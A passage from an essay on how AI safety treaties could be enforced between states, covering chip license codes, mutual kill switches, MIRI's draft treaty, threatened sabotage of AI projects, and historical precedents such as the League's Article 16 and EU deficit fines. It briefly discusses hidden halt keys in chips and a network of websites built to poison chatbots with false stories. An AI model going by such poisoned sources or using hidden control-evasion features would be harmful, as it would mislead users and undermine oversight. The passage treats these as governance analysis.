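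Treaty-following agents restrain individual officials, and they may prevent violations that nobody ordered. But they give no one power over an unwilling state, because a government that decides to break the treaty can retrain or replace them unless something outside its control prevents this. Chips that run only approved agents might prevent it, but the enforcement power would then come from the chips.

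### An enforcer that rivals build together

Finnveden and colleagues speculate that states which disagree but are willing to compromise could design AI systems that embody the compromise, and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military ones. They point out that commitment problems are one of three standard explanations for why rational parties fight, along with each side hiding what it knows and some prizes being impossible to divide. An AI inspector could reduce the secrecy, while an AI enforcer would address the commitment problem by letting each side accept a bargain today without worrying that the other would abandon it after growing stronger.

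The argument for automatic enforcement is sound if the AI enforcer already has its weapons. It would not need to win an election or protect its exports, so these concerns, which make governments hesitate, would not affect its decision. If its designers succeeded, it would punish a violation because that was its goal. The argument does not address how long such an arrangement could last.

But the proposal moves the commitment problem to an earlier point. Leskelä describes the same difficulty with strategic delegation, in which someone bargains through an agent with different incentives. A company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, so that a rival's threats to start a price war have less effect. This works only if the rival believes the owners will not change the manager's instructions. Likewise, a state gains nothing from an AI enforcer unless its rivals believe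 it has given up control.

States would have to give up much of their military force to make an enforcer stronger than any one of them. Suppose two states have 100 units of force each and transfer the same share to the enforcer. Each must hand over more than a third, because the enforcer needs more than either state has left. At 34 units each, the enforcer would have 68 and each state 66. If one state starts with 150 units and the other with 50, the share rises to about 43 percent, and the stronger state has to contribute three times as much as its rival. These figures treat all force as alike, but a state that secretly kept a few nuclear weapons might be able to defy a much larger enforcer.

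The transfer would be dangerous because whichever state disarmed first would be exposed until the other followed. The order of steps in the Baruch Plan raised the same problem. The two states could make the transfer in small, matched installments and have AI inspectors check each one. That would limit what either could gain by stopping halfway, but until the enforcer was strong enough to act, each installment would still depend on the states' willingness to continue.

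## Whether great powers would still be exempt

In Article 43 of the UN Charter, states promised to supply the Security Council, under special agreements, with enough armed force to punish a violator. The United Nations' *Article 43*, which covers the UN's early years, reports that no state signed such an agreement, and none has since. The Council therefore has no army of its own, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision to borrow forces from states.

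An AI inspector would not change either fact. Automatic enforcement might, because a penalty that takes effect inside the violator's own computers would not require a vote or an army.

### The veto and the missing army

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto in the UN Security Council. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so any of the five can veto such measures against itself.

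A permanent member of the Security Council can also use its veto to protect its friends, as Russia and China did for Iran in September 2026. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that other recent vetoes have blocked several resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and for an end to the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February. The General Assembly now meets to discuss each veto, but it cannot overturn one.

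The work of creating a UN army fell to the Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members. Its report of 30 April 1947 had 41 articles, and the five agreed unconditionally on 25 of them. They disagreed mainly on these points:

| Question | Soviet Union | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| How much each of the five would contribute | Equal forces, with the same mix of land, sea and air units, unless the Council allowed an exception | Comparable forces overall, with different mixes |
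| Bases | Assistance and rights of passage, with no mention of bases | Britain, China and the United States wanted a general right to use available bases; France wanted the agreements to name them |
| Where forces would wait between operations | At home, or in defeated enemy countries | Britain, China and the United States would have let each state choose any place it had a legal right to use; France wanted a list of permitted kinds of place |
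| When forces would go home | Within 30 to 90 days of finishing, unless the Council decided otherwise | As soon as possible, on dates set by the Council |

Each side had military reasons for its position. The Soviet Union had no working aircraft carriers in 1947, so strictly equal contributions would have given the UN none unless the Council made an exception. The American version would have let the United States supply much of the naval and air power and base it near the Soviet Union. Some disagreements crossed East-West lines. France and China wanted the right to take their forces back in self-defense or a national emergency, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would not accept.

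The Council debated the report in June and July 1947, failed to agree on the size of the contributions, and stopped discussing it after 15 July. According to a 1948 New Zealand parliamentary paper, the unresolved points were the great powers' shares and the location of their forces.

The articles that the five permanent members did accept would have kept them exempt anyway. The five would have supplied most of the force at first, only the Council could have sent it into action, and each contingent would have kept its own national commander. Using this army against the United States would have required an American vote and perhaps American troops. The five were arguing about the balance of power among themselves, and a compromise on every disputed article would still have left each of them safe from the army.

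### Punishing a state with nuclear weapons

Attacking a nuclear-armed state would still be dangerous if the veto were abolished. Suppose an air strike on a violator carries a 1 percent risk of a nuclear reply that would kill 10 million people. The expected death toll is 100,000, so a government would order the strike only to prevent something comparably terrible. Automating the strike might make the threat more believable, but a nuclear reply would still kill as many people.

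North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that these did not stop the program. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States bombed both over actual or suspected weapons programs. The contrast suggests that nuclear weapons protect a state from attack, but North Korea could already shell Seoul before it had a bomb, and it has China as an ally.

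Nuclear weapons protect a state less against economic penalties than against military attack. Western governments have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022 while keeping their own armies out of the war in Ukraine. An automatic response would therefore be much less likely to start a war if it withheld something a nuclear-armed state needs, such as license codes for its chips, than if it destroyed something the state owns. Withholding the codes still carries some risk, because a state that thought its survival was at stake could threaten whoever was withholding them.

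### Who holds the keys

The argument that automation would end the exemption is strongest for monthly license codes, because a chip without a current code stops working whether it is in Nevada, Shanghai or Nairobi. Enforcement would not require anyone to propose a resolution against a great power, which that power could then veto.

How equal this would be depends on who issues the codes. Suppose five states each issue one code a month for every chip, and each always approves its own chips. The number of codes that a chip needs then determines who is exempt:

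| Codes needed to run | What it takes to stop one state's chips |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody else can stop them |
| 2 | All four other states must refuse |
| 3 | Three of the other four must refuse |
| 4 | Two of the other four must refuse |
| 5 | Any one of the other four can stop them |

If a chip needs only one code, every issuer is as safe from punishment as a permanent member of the Security Council. If it needs two, a great power needs one loyal ally to be exempt. If it needs all five, no issuer is exempt, but any of them can shut down all the others, including those that have complied. Requiring three codes is a reasonable compromise for five states that do not trust one another, though a great power would have to accept that three weaker states could together stop its data centers.

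Two rivals could make a simpler bargain. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Both countries would then face the same penalty, and either could impose it without the other's consent.

Such switches could be dangerous in a crisis. The country that acted first might disable its rival's AI systems and keep its own, so both would have a reason to act early. To remove that advantage, each country's switch would have to keep working after that country's data centers went down. Monthly codes carry less of this risk because a country that stopped receiving them would have up to a month before its chips stopped, and it could withhold its own codes in reply.

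#### How the exemption could return

Great powers would probably write the rule, and its wording could favor them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals to regulate training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, running at half their peak speed would reach the lowest threshold in about a day and a half and the highest in about 40 years. A low limit would restrict universities and small companies worldwide, while a high one would affect mainly the richest companies, most of them in the United States and China.

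Even a strict limit that applies to every country can preserve an existing lead. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but owners of models already trained above that limit could keep using them. Other countries would have no right to use those models and could not train their own.

Great powers could also keep a halt key, the technical or legal power to suspend the enforcement system. A state with this key could suspend the system before a penalty took effect, without having to defeat the finding of violation. The public could find this harder to see than a veto, which ambassadors cast in an open meeting. An engineer might use a halt key that few people knew existed, especially if a government had hidden it in the chips' design.

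Finally, a great power could make chips that need no codes. China already has large chip companies, including Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC, and the United States has Intel as well as influence over foreign suppliers. Most countries have no comparable industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to break the treaty. Their draft treaty instead leaves both in place under supervision, so a country that expelled the inspectors from its chip factories could start again much sooner. This would be easier for a great power than for a country that imports all its chips.

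Hardware locks could therefore weaken the exemption considerably, but only if great powers gave up sole control of the codes, the halt key and the factories. Otherwise, a country's ability to escape punishment would depend on its position in the chip industry instead of its seat on the Security Council.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop countries from building artificial superintelligence, probably for decades. MIRI believes that this kind of AI, which would be far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, could cause human extinction.

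An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve each change.

The veto has different effects in different parts of the draft. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any member country, needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Because these runs are blocked by default, either inspector's refusal restrains the great powers as well as everyone else. China could, for example, block a run in California without proving a violation.

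Investigations and penalties go ahead only if both council members agree. The United States could therefore block a surprise inspection of a suspected American site. It could also block a formal finding that it broke the treaty, which would lead to sanctions or an order to give up chips. Legally, both countries would be as exempt from punishment as they are at the UN.

But the draft lets a member act without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member may then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is no time, and it must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

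This removes the veto over force, but only countries with enough military power could use the permission against a great power. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data center, China would probably retaliate despite the clause it had signed years earlier. The review would be unlikely to change that, since the United States could veto any conclusion that the attack was unjustified.

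The mutual switches would let the two countries enforce the treaty on each other without attacking anyone, so including them would do more than the military clause to end the exemption. Scher and colleagues mention them only as an option for governments worried about withdrawal, and leave them out of the draft.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the great powers fewer privileges. It proposes a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a site in the United States or China. This is much closer to equality, but Washington and Beijing would have to give up the veto, which the United States has never done despite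 Baruch's opposition to it. They are more likely to sign the version with vetoes.

### Threatened sabotage

Great powers might also restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tries to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that rivals would do so because the builder could use the system to dominate them if it kept control, and every country would be in danger if it lost control.

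The sabotage could begin with spying and cyberattacks and end with missiles. It would need no vote, and the countries closest to building superintelligence would be the main targets, so the scheme has no legal exemption. The sabotage is a form of denial, since its purpose is to stop the project. But it is not automatic enforcement, because a government would still have to decide on each attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such attacks are feasible because the most advanced projects need huge data centers that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage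 it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It might as well try. Let V be the value of success, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K any further harm that the attack causes. Leaving aside the cost of the project, the threat deters only if

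K ≥ V × (1 − s) / s

If K is zero, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, K must be at least 11 percent of the value of success for the threat to work. If sabotage works half the time, K must be at least equal to that value.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme can be useful even if it does not stop a determined country. That country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a fair answer, but it falls well short of showing that the scheme would prevent superintelligence. They also do not believe that a country would continue at all costs once it expected to be attacked.

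The most serious objection is that the builder may protect itself well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would then have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage countries from protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, but every government has good reasons to protect its AI from thieves.

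They compare their proposal to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. In that case, a great power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of whether China and the United States would attack each other. Rehman and colleagues also worry about attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that better monitoring and agreed limits would reduce it. They are probably right about the race, but a policy of early sabotage still gives governments more occasions to act on a mistake.

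### Equality between two powers and equality for everyone

An agreement could treat the United States and China as equals while giving both more power than other members. Under MIRI's draft, American inspectors can stop Chinese training runs and Chinese inspectors can stop American ones. Both can also stop Brazilian runs, but Brazil cannot stop theirs. The United States and China could also amend the treaty together without other members' consent, though those members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years.

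The threat of sabotage divides countries in a similar way. A country with a large intelligence service and skilled hackers could carry out attacks as well as suffer them, while most others could only suffer them. Even some strong countries would lose from these arrangements. Britain, France and Russia have vetoes at the UN but no guaranteed seat on MIRI's council. Scher and colleagues allow for more members and accept that such countries will join only if it suits their interests. Russia would be very hard to force into a treaty because it has nuclear weapons, whatever its legal position. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear-armed country with a weak AI program might prefer war to watching a rival win.

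Most countries would face pressure to accept their lower position. MIRI's draft offers members security and access to AI for permitted uses. It denies advanced chips to countries outside the treaty and allows sanctions and Protective Actions against them. Today a country that dislikes the terms set by either the United States or China can try to buy chips or AI services from the other. If the two governments agreed on the terms, that choice would largely disappear.

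Unequal terms do not necessarily prevent a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties despite its exception for five nuclear powers. It promised the other members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many also gained from knowing that their neighbors would not build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join and acquired nuclear weapons. A country that stayed outside an AI treaty could use the chips it already had, but it would struggle to replace them.

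Smaller countries would have some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the two would need others to join. Some smaller countries also control parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is home to TSMC, ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Because China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the treaty without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have obligations under the treaty but no vote.

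These countries could refuse to install locks in chips until they received a share of the codes. In the example with five issuers, a rule requiring three codes would let the three smaller ones stop either great power's chips if they acted together. They would need to negotiate as a group, since Washington or Beijing could offer each of them a separate deal. They could also insist that the treaty expire unless its members renewed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and its members gave up that leverage when they made it permanent in 1995.

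Countries without a chip industry could offer to host data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI equipment to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. A host would then have physical control of a great power's chips, which it would not get through the UN or any of the proposed councils. The great powers would have to believe that the host would not favor their rival, and the host would need protection from an owner that wanted its chips back.

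## The loss of political discretion

A treaty that bound great and small powers equally would still take from all of them the freedom to decide how to respond to each violation. Suppose an AI inspector reports that Japan has exceeded a cap on training runs. The American government may want to spare an ally that hosts its military bases. It may prefer to keep quiet in return for a trade concession, or it may believe that an engineer made an honest mistake. If the violator is China and the report arrives during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials may fear that a penalty would start a war. In either case, Congress may expect a say before American companies lose a customer.

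Some of these reasons for inaction are better than others. A treaty soon becomes worthless if governments always spare their friends, but avoiding a war may be worth leaving a violation unpunished. Treaty designers can't easily remove the freedom to spare friends while keeping the freedom to avoid war, because a government that wants to protect a friend can always say it fears a war.

Legislatures also guard their role in these decisions. In October 1921, the US Senate approved a separate peace treaty with Germany on the condition that the United States not join any of the international bodies the treaty opened to it until Congress passed an act allowing it to do so, according to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

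Governments have twice written penalties that were supposed to follow a violation more or less automatically, and both times they recovered their discretion.

### Article 16 of the League Covenant

Members of the League of Nations promised to try arbitration or the League's Council before going to war. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, a member that broke this promise was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the others, who agreed to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. These sanctions did not require a vote, but the article did not specify who would decide whether a member had broken its promise.

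In October 1921, less than two years after the Covenant took effect, the League's Assembly adopted resolutions on how to apply the article. A newspaper reprinted them in 1935 under the title *Economic Sanctions*. They loosened almost every part of it:

| Article 16 | The 1921 resolutions |
|---|---|
| A breach is an act of war against every member | A breach entitles other members to go to war, but the League should try economic pressure first |
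| No one named to find a breach | Each member decides for itself whether a breach has occurred |
| Sanctions begin immediately | The Council recommends a starting date, and some members may start later |
| Members cut all trade and financial relations | The Council recommends a plan for each case, and measures may become harsher over time |

According to the tenth resolution, nobody could decide the measures in detail beforehand. The resolutions were guidance to be used until amendments to the Covenant came into force, and the amendments on sanctions never did. Each member was free to decide whether it believed a breach had occurred, but a member that believed one had occurred still had a duty to act.

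League members used this freedom differently each time. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria, but members did little more than refuse to recognize the regime Japan set up there. The Council expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after it attacked Finland in November 1939. Only Italy faced economic sanctions. It invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and the Council's members found a breach four days later, so verification was quick. But the sanctions left out oil, because Britain and France feared a war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

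The British and French fears were reasonable, though their restraint did not keep Italy from allying with Germany. Better inspection would have changed nothing, since everyone already knew that Italy had invaded. A truly automatic embargo would have included oil, and it might have stopped the invasion or started the war that Britain and France wanted to avoid. The two governments could not tell which would happen, so they had good reason to keep the decision for themselves.

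### The European Union's deficit rules

Countries in the European Union promise to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks their figures and recommends action. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides whether to act. Countries that use the euro can face fines.

In November 2003 the Commission asked the Council's ministers to find that France and Germany had done too little to reduce their deficits, but the vote fell short of the required majority. The ministers then adopted conclusions that suspended the deficit procedure as long as the two countries kept some new promises. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled those conclusions because the Council had departed from its own rules. But the court also accepted that the procedure stops in practice whenever ministers cannot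 agree to continue it. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council therefore still made the final decision on fines.

After the euro area's debt crisis, the EU tried to take that last word away. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) set out a new sequence:

1. Ministers find that a country has not taken effective action on its deficit.
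2. Within 20 days, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP.
3. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, a demanding weighted majority, rejects it within ten days.
4. The Commission may recommend a smaller fine, or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the country asks for this within ten days of the finding and gives reasons.

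Germany, which had benefited from the 2003 suspension, was instrumental in giving the Commission these powers, according to Dawn's *EU abandons budget fines against Spain, Portugal* (2016).

Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent against 2.5, according to cep's *Decision on fines for Spain and Portugal* (2016). On 12 July the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. The standard fines would have been about €2.16 billion for Spain and €359 million for Portugal. Both countries asked not to be fined, and on 27 July the Commission agreed.

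The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), on Portugal, found no exceptional economic circumstances. It also rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, on the grounds that the fine was too small to matter. It still canceled the fine, citing earlier budget cuts, reforms and new promises. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017) did much the same for Spain.

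Politics explains the outcome better. Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, and DW's *No fines for overspending Spain, Portugal* (2016) reported that the Commission feared the public would not understand sanctions. According to Business Recorder, EU sources said that Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister and usually a strict defender of the rules, had called several commissioners to ask them not to fine Spain, where a fellow conservative led the government. German officials did not deny it.

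Ministers could have overruled the Commission and imposed fines, but Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* reports that they were unwilling to. The new voting rule also made leniency harder to reverse. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2016) points out that a fine proposed by the Commission would have stood unless two-thirds of the ministers opposed it. Once the Commission proposed zero, ministers needed a large majority to impose a fine rather than to block one.

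By 2021 the EU had fined no country, including Spain and Portugal, for breaking the deficit rules. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, interviewed 22 European and national officials about cases in which the Commission could have sought fines after the reform. In 2013 the Commission found that Belgium had not taken effective action but never recommended a fine. In 2015 it did not make that finding about France, so the question of a fine did not arise. Sacher argues that Commission officials thought punishment inappropriate and used the flexibility in the rules to avoid it.

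Each time, people exercised discretion at whatever decision remained before the penalty. League members did so when deciding whether a breach had occurred, ministers in 2003 when voting, and the Commission in 2016 when making its recommendation. An AI inspector and an automatic response would leave no such decision between the violation and the penalty. Governments would then look for discretion elsewhere. They could agree to raise a cap the week after an ally exceeded it, or delay an update that would help the inspector detect what the ally was doing.

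The deficit rules are weaker evidence than the League about how governments would treat dangerous weapons or AI. One country's deficit usually harms its partners slowly, and a fine takes money from a government that is already short of it, so the partners lost little by forgiving violations. Governments might be stricter about a violation that threatened their survival, though they would also have more reason to fear retaliation.

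### When discretion makes a treaty better

Economics and law offer a reasonable argument for discretion. Nobody can write a contract that covers every future event, so a rule that makes sense when governments sign it will sometimes produce results none of them wanted.

One solution is an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a rule temporarily under agreed conditions. In their 2001 model of trade agreements, Rosendorff and Milner find that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using the clause carries a penalty. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, nobody uses the clause, and a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement instead.

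Suppose that a government normally loses 4 units of political support a year by keeping a trade rule, but loses 30 in a slump. Breaking the rule for a year does 12 units of harm to its partners, and an escape clause lets the government break it if it compensates them. If the clause required 3 units of compensation a year, the government would break the rule every year. If it required 40, the government would never use the clause, and in a slump it might leave the treaty. If it required 12, the government would use the clause only in a slump and would fully compensate its partners.

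In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international institution only confirms that a government that used the escape clause has paid for doing so. It does not force payment. An AI inspector could do this job well, and a deposit could supply the money. This arrangement would be stricter than the treatment of Spain and Portugal in 2016, when both paid nothing even though they did not meet the conditions for exceptional circumstances.

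In an AI treaty, a priced exception could cover a late report, a monitoring device that is down for a week, or a training run slightly over the cap. It could not sensibly cover a run that might produce an uncontrollable system, because no payment would compensate the other parties for that.

### Whether AI could supply the judgment

Automatic enforcement can be less crude than a chip that counts operations and stops at a limit, because a language model can read a treaty and consider what its drafters were trying to achieve. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes government AI agents that refuse orders to break a treaty, and examines how they could interpret one. The agents could apply the rules that international lawyers already use, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

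An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other international law that binds them. If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, the interpreter may consult the negotiating records.

These rules could make an AI inspector both stricter and more lenient than a system that only counts operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a company does ten runs of 2 × 10²³ operations each and merges the resulting models. The counting system would record ten lawful runs. An AI inspector applying the treaty's purpose would probably treat them as one run at twice the limit. It might also excuse a run that went slightly over the limit because a power failure forced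 the computers to repeat some work.

Applying the rules would be harder than stating them. Negotiation records are often scattered or closed to the public. Evidence of how states apply a treaty is easy to fake, and a model may give more weight to a claim because many documents repeat it. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A government could use the same method to spread false accounts of how states had applied a treaty. The best defense is to restrict the inspector to records that the parties have authenticated.

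Impartiality is a harder problem. A treaty term may have several defensible readings, and government lawyers usually choose the one that favors their side. *Treaty-Following AI* expects governments to want the same from their own agents, so each side would keep the treaty slightly differently. That may be tolerable when each agent only restrains itself, but it is much less so when the choice of reading determines whether a state is penalized. A shared enforcer would therefore need a single reading that both sides had accepted.

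The parties could settle many such questions in advance. The Vienna Convention lets them give a word a special meaning, which would help with terms such as "self-replication" that have no settled definition in international law. They could also agree that agents should look mainly at how other treaty-following agents have applied a rule. That would make the agents' interpretations more consistent and harder to manipulate with false records. But if the first agents made a mistake, the others might copy it.

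For questions the drafters missed, *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a human tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, such as the ten merged runs, before the treaty took effect, and governments could check that every agent gave the same answers. This is the most useful part of the proposal because states would learn how the system treats difficult cases before giving it any power.

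A tribunal can also start to interpret rules in ways its members did not intend. The World Trade Organization's appeals body interpreted trade law more broadly than the United States wanted. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear appeals. An AI enforcer that depended on a tribunal's rulings could lose that guidance in the same way.

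Even perfect interpretation can establish only whether a state broke the rule. In 2016 the ministers had already found that Spain broke it, and in 1935 nearly everyone agreed that Italy had. Governments disagreed about whether punishment was wise, and that depended on Brexit, the threat from Germany and their own interests.

The designers could tell an AI enforcer to consider such things too, for example by having it withhold a penalty if it estimated the risk of war at more than 1 percent. But a violator that knew this could move missiles, put its forces on alert and make threats until the estimate passed that limit. Keeping the limit secret would make this harder, but other states would then be less sure that the enforcer would act. Discretion weakens the threat of a penalty whether a person or a machine exercises it. A government at least answers to voters or a legislature for its decision,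 but neither could remove an AI enforcer that wrongly withheld a penalty.

### Three degrees of automation

Treaty designers can automate some steps and leave others to governments. The main options keep different amounts of discretion:

| Design | What governments can still do | What it gives up in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic finding, political response | Decide whether and how to punish | A violator can still expect governments to do nothing |
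| Automatic response unless a vote stops it | Spare a violator if enough of them agree | A violator with enough friends is safe |
| Automatic response after a short appeal | Correct a mistaken finding | A fast violation may be complete before the penalty arrives |

#### An automatic finding with a political response

President Trump announced at the United Nations in September 2025 an effort to build an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system should support human analysts and never decide whether a state complied. The system would flag unusual patterns, such as a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases. The state concerned would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing, and governments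 would then consult if questions remained.

Human judgment would be useful here because some states make more information public than others. In 2025, 113 states filed the convention's voluntary annual reports, but 74 of them restricted access to their reports. A system that used only public data would mostly flag the states that publish the most. Governments could allow for this bias before responding, but automatic penalties would fall mostly on the most open states.

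This design is the easiest for states to accept because they give up almost nothing. A prompt and public finding would make it harder for a government to pretend not to know about a friend's violation. But the finding against Italy was also prompt and public, so the chance of a serious response might hardly change.

#### An automatic response with a vote to stop it

The EU's reversed vote and the Iran snapback both belong to this type. Its credibility depends heavily on how many votes it takes to stop a penalty. Suppose a council has 15 members, each as likely as not to want the penalty stopped, and they decide independently. If inspectors detect 90 percent of violations, the threshold affects deterrence as follows:

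| Votes needed to stop the penalty | Chance that the penalty goes ahead | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 85% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 98% | 1.1 |

Real governments do not vote independently. A great power with eight reliable friends would be safe under the first rule and at risk under the other two. A threshold of 12 keeps most of the threat's credibility and still lets governments stop a penalty that nearly all of them consider a mistake, such as one that might start a war.

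The vote does not safeguard enforcement if officials can keep the penalty from being proposed, as the European Commission did, or if governments wait years to complain, as they did with Iran. An AI inspector could help because its finding could start the procedure without anyone's permission. An ally of the violator would then have to ask openly for leniency and persuade others to vote for it.

A vote works less well between two powers. The violator will stop the penalty if either power can do so alone. If both must agree to stop it, the violator depends on its rival's mercy, which is what a government in a crisis would fear. The United States and China would probably have to give the deciding vote to countries they both trusted, and there may not be many.

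#### A short delay for appeal

An appeal protects a state from a false alarm without letting governments forgive a real violation, but only if the judges confine themselves to the facts. The EU's ten-day window for applications did not limit the review in this way. Spain applied one day after the finding and Portugal after six. Neither had to show that the finding was wrong, and the Commission was free to consider whether a fine was desirable.

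Delay can also defeat a treaty's purpose. About 2,300 H100 chips running at half their peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in ten days, so a suspected site that kept running during the appeal might finish the forbidden model before the judges ruled. The site should therefore stop at once, and the judges should then decide whether it may restart and whether to impose a harsher penalty.

Stopping first causes little disruption if false alarms are rare. With the inspector described earlier, a compliant state with 500 sites would lose about 0.01 percent of its operating time if each false alarm led to a ten-day stop. A stop could still do serious harm at a site that ran a hospital system or an air defense network, so the treaty would need to let such work continue elsewhere under supervision.

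The three designs can also work together. A finding could automatically pause operations at the suspected site and bring in human inspectors, with a short appeal to correct factual mistakes. Sanctions against the whole country could follow unless 12 of 15 members voted to stop them, and any use of force could require a fresh decision by governments. This gives governments the most discretion where a mistake would do the most harm. It also leaves the threat of force, which may be the only threat that matters to a determined great power, about as uncertain as it is today.

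## Irreversibility and the right to leave

A government might give up some of its discretion for a few years but refuse to give it up permanently. Ordinary treaties rarely require a permanent commitment, because most let a state leave. Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It has to describe those events to the other members and the Security Council, but the treaty gives them no power to refuse the withdrawal.

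North Korea is the only state that has used this clause. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Many members still do not recognize the withdrawal, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

States rarely leave multilateral treaties. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010 and 572 cases in which a state left while others stayed, about one for every 130 ratifications. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, as cited in Couveinhes Matsumoto's *Présentation La dénonciation des traités* (2022). The counts may differ partly because Schmidt leaves out withdrawals that several states coordinated. In the seven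 years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it, while states outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably leave anyway.

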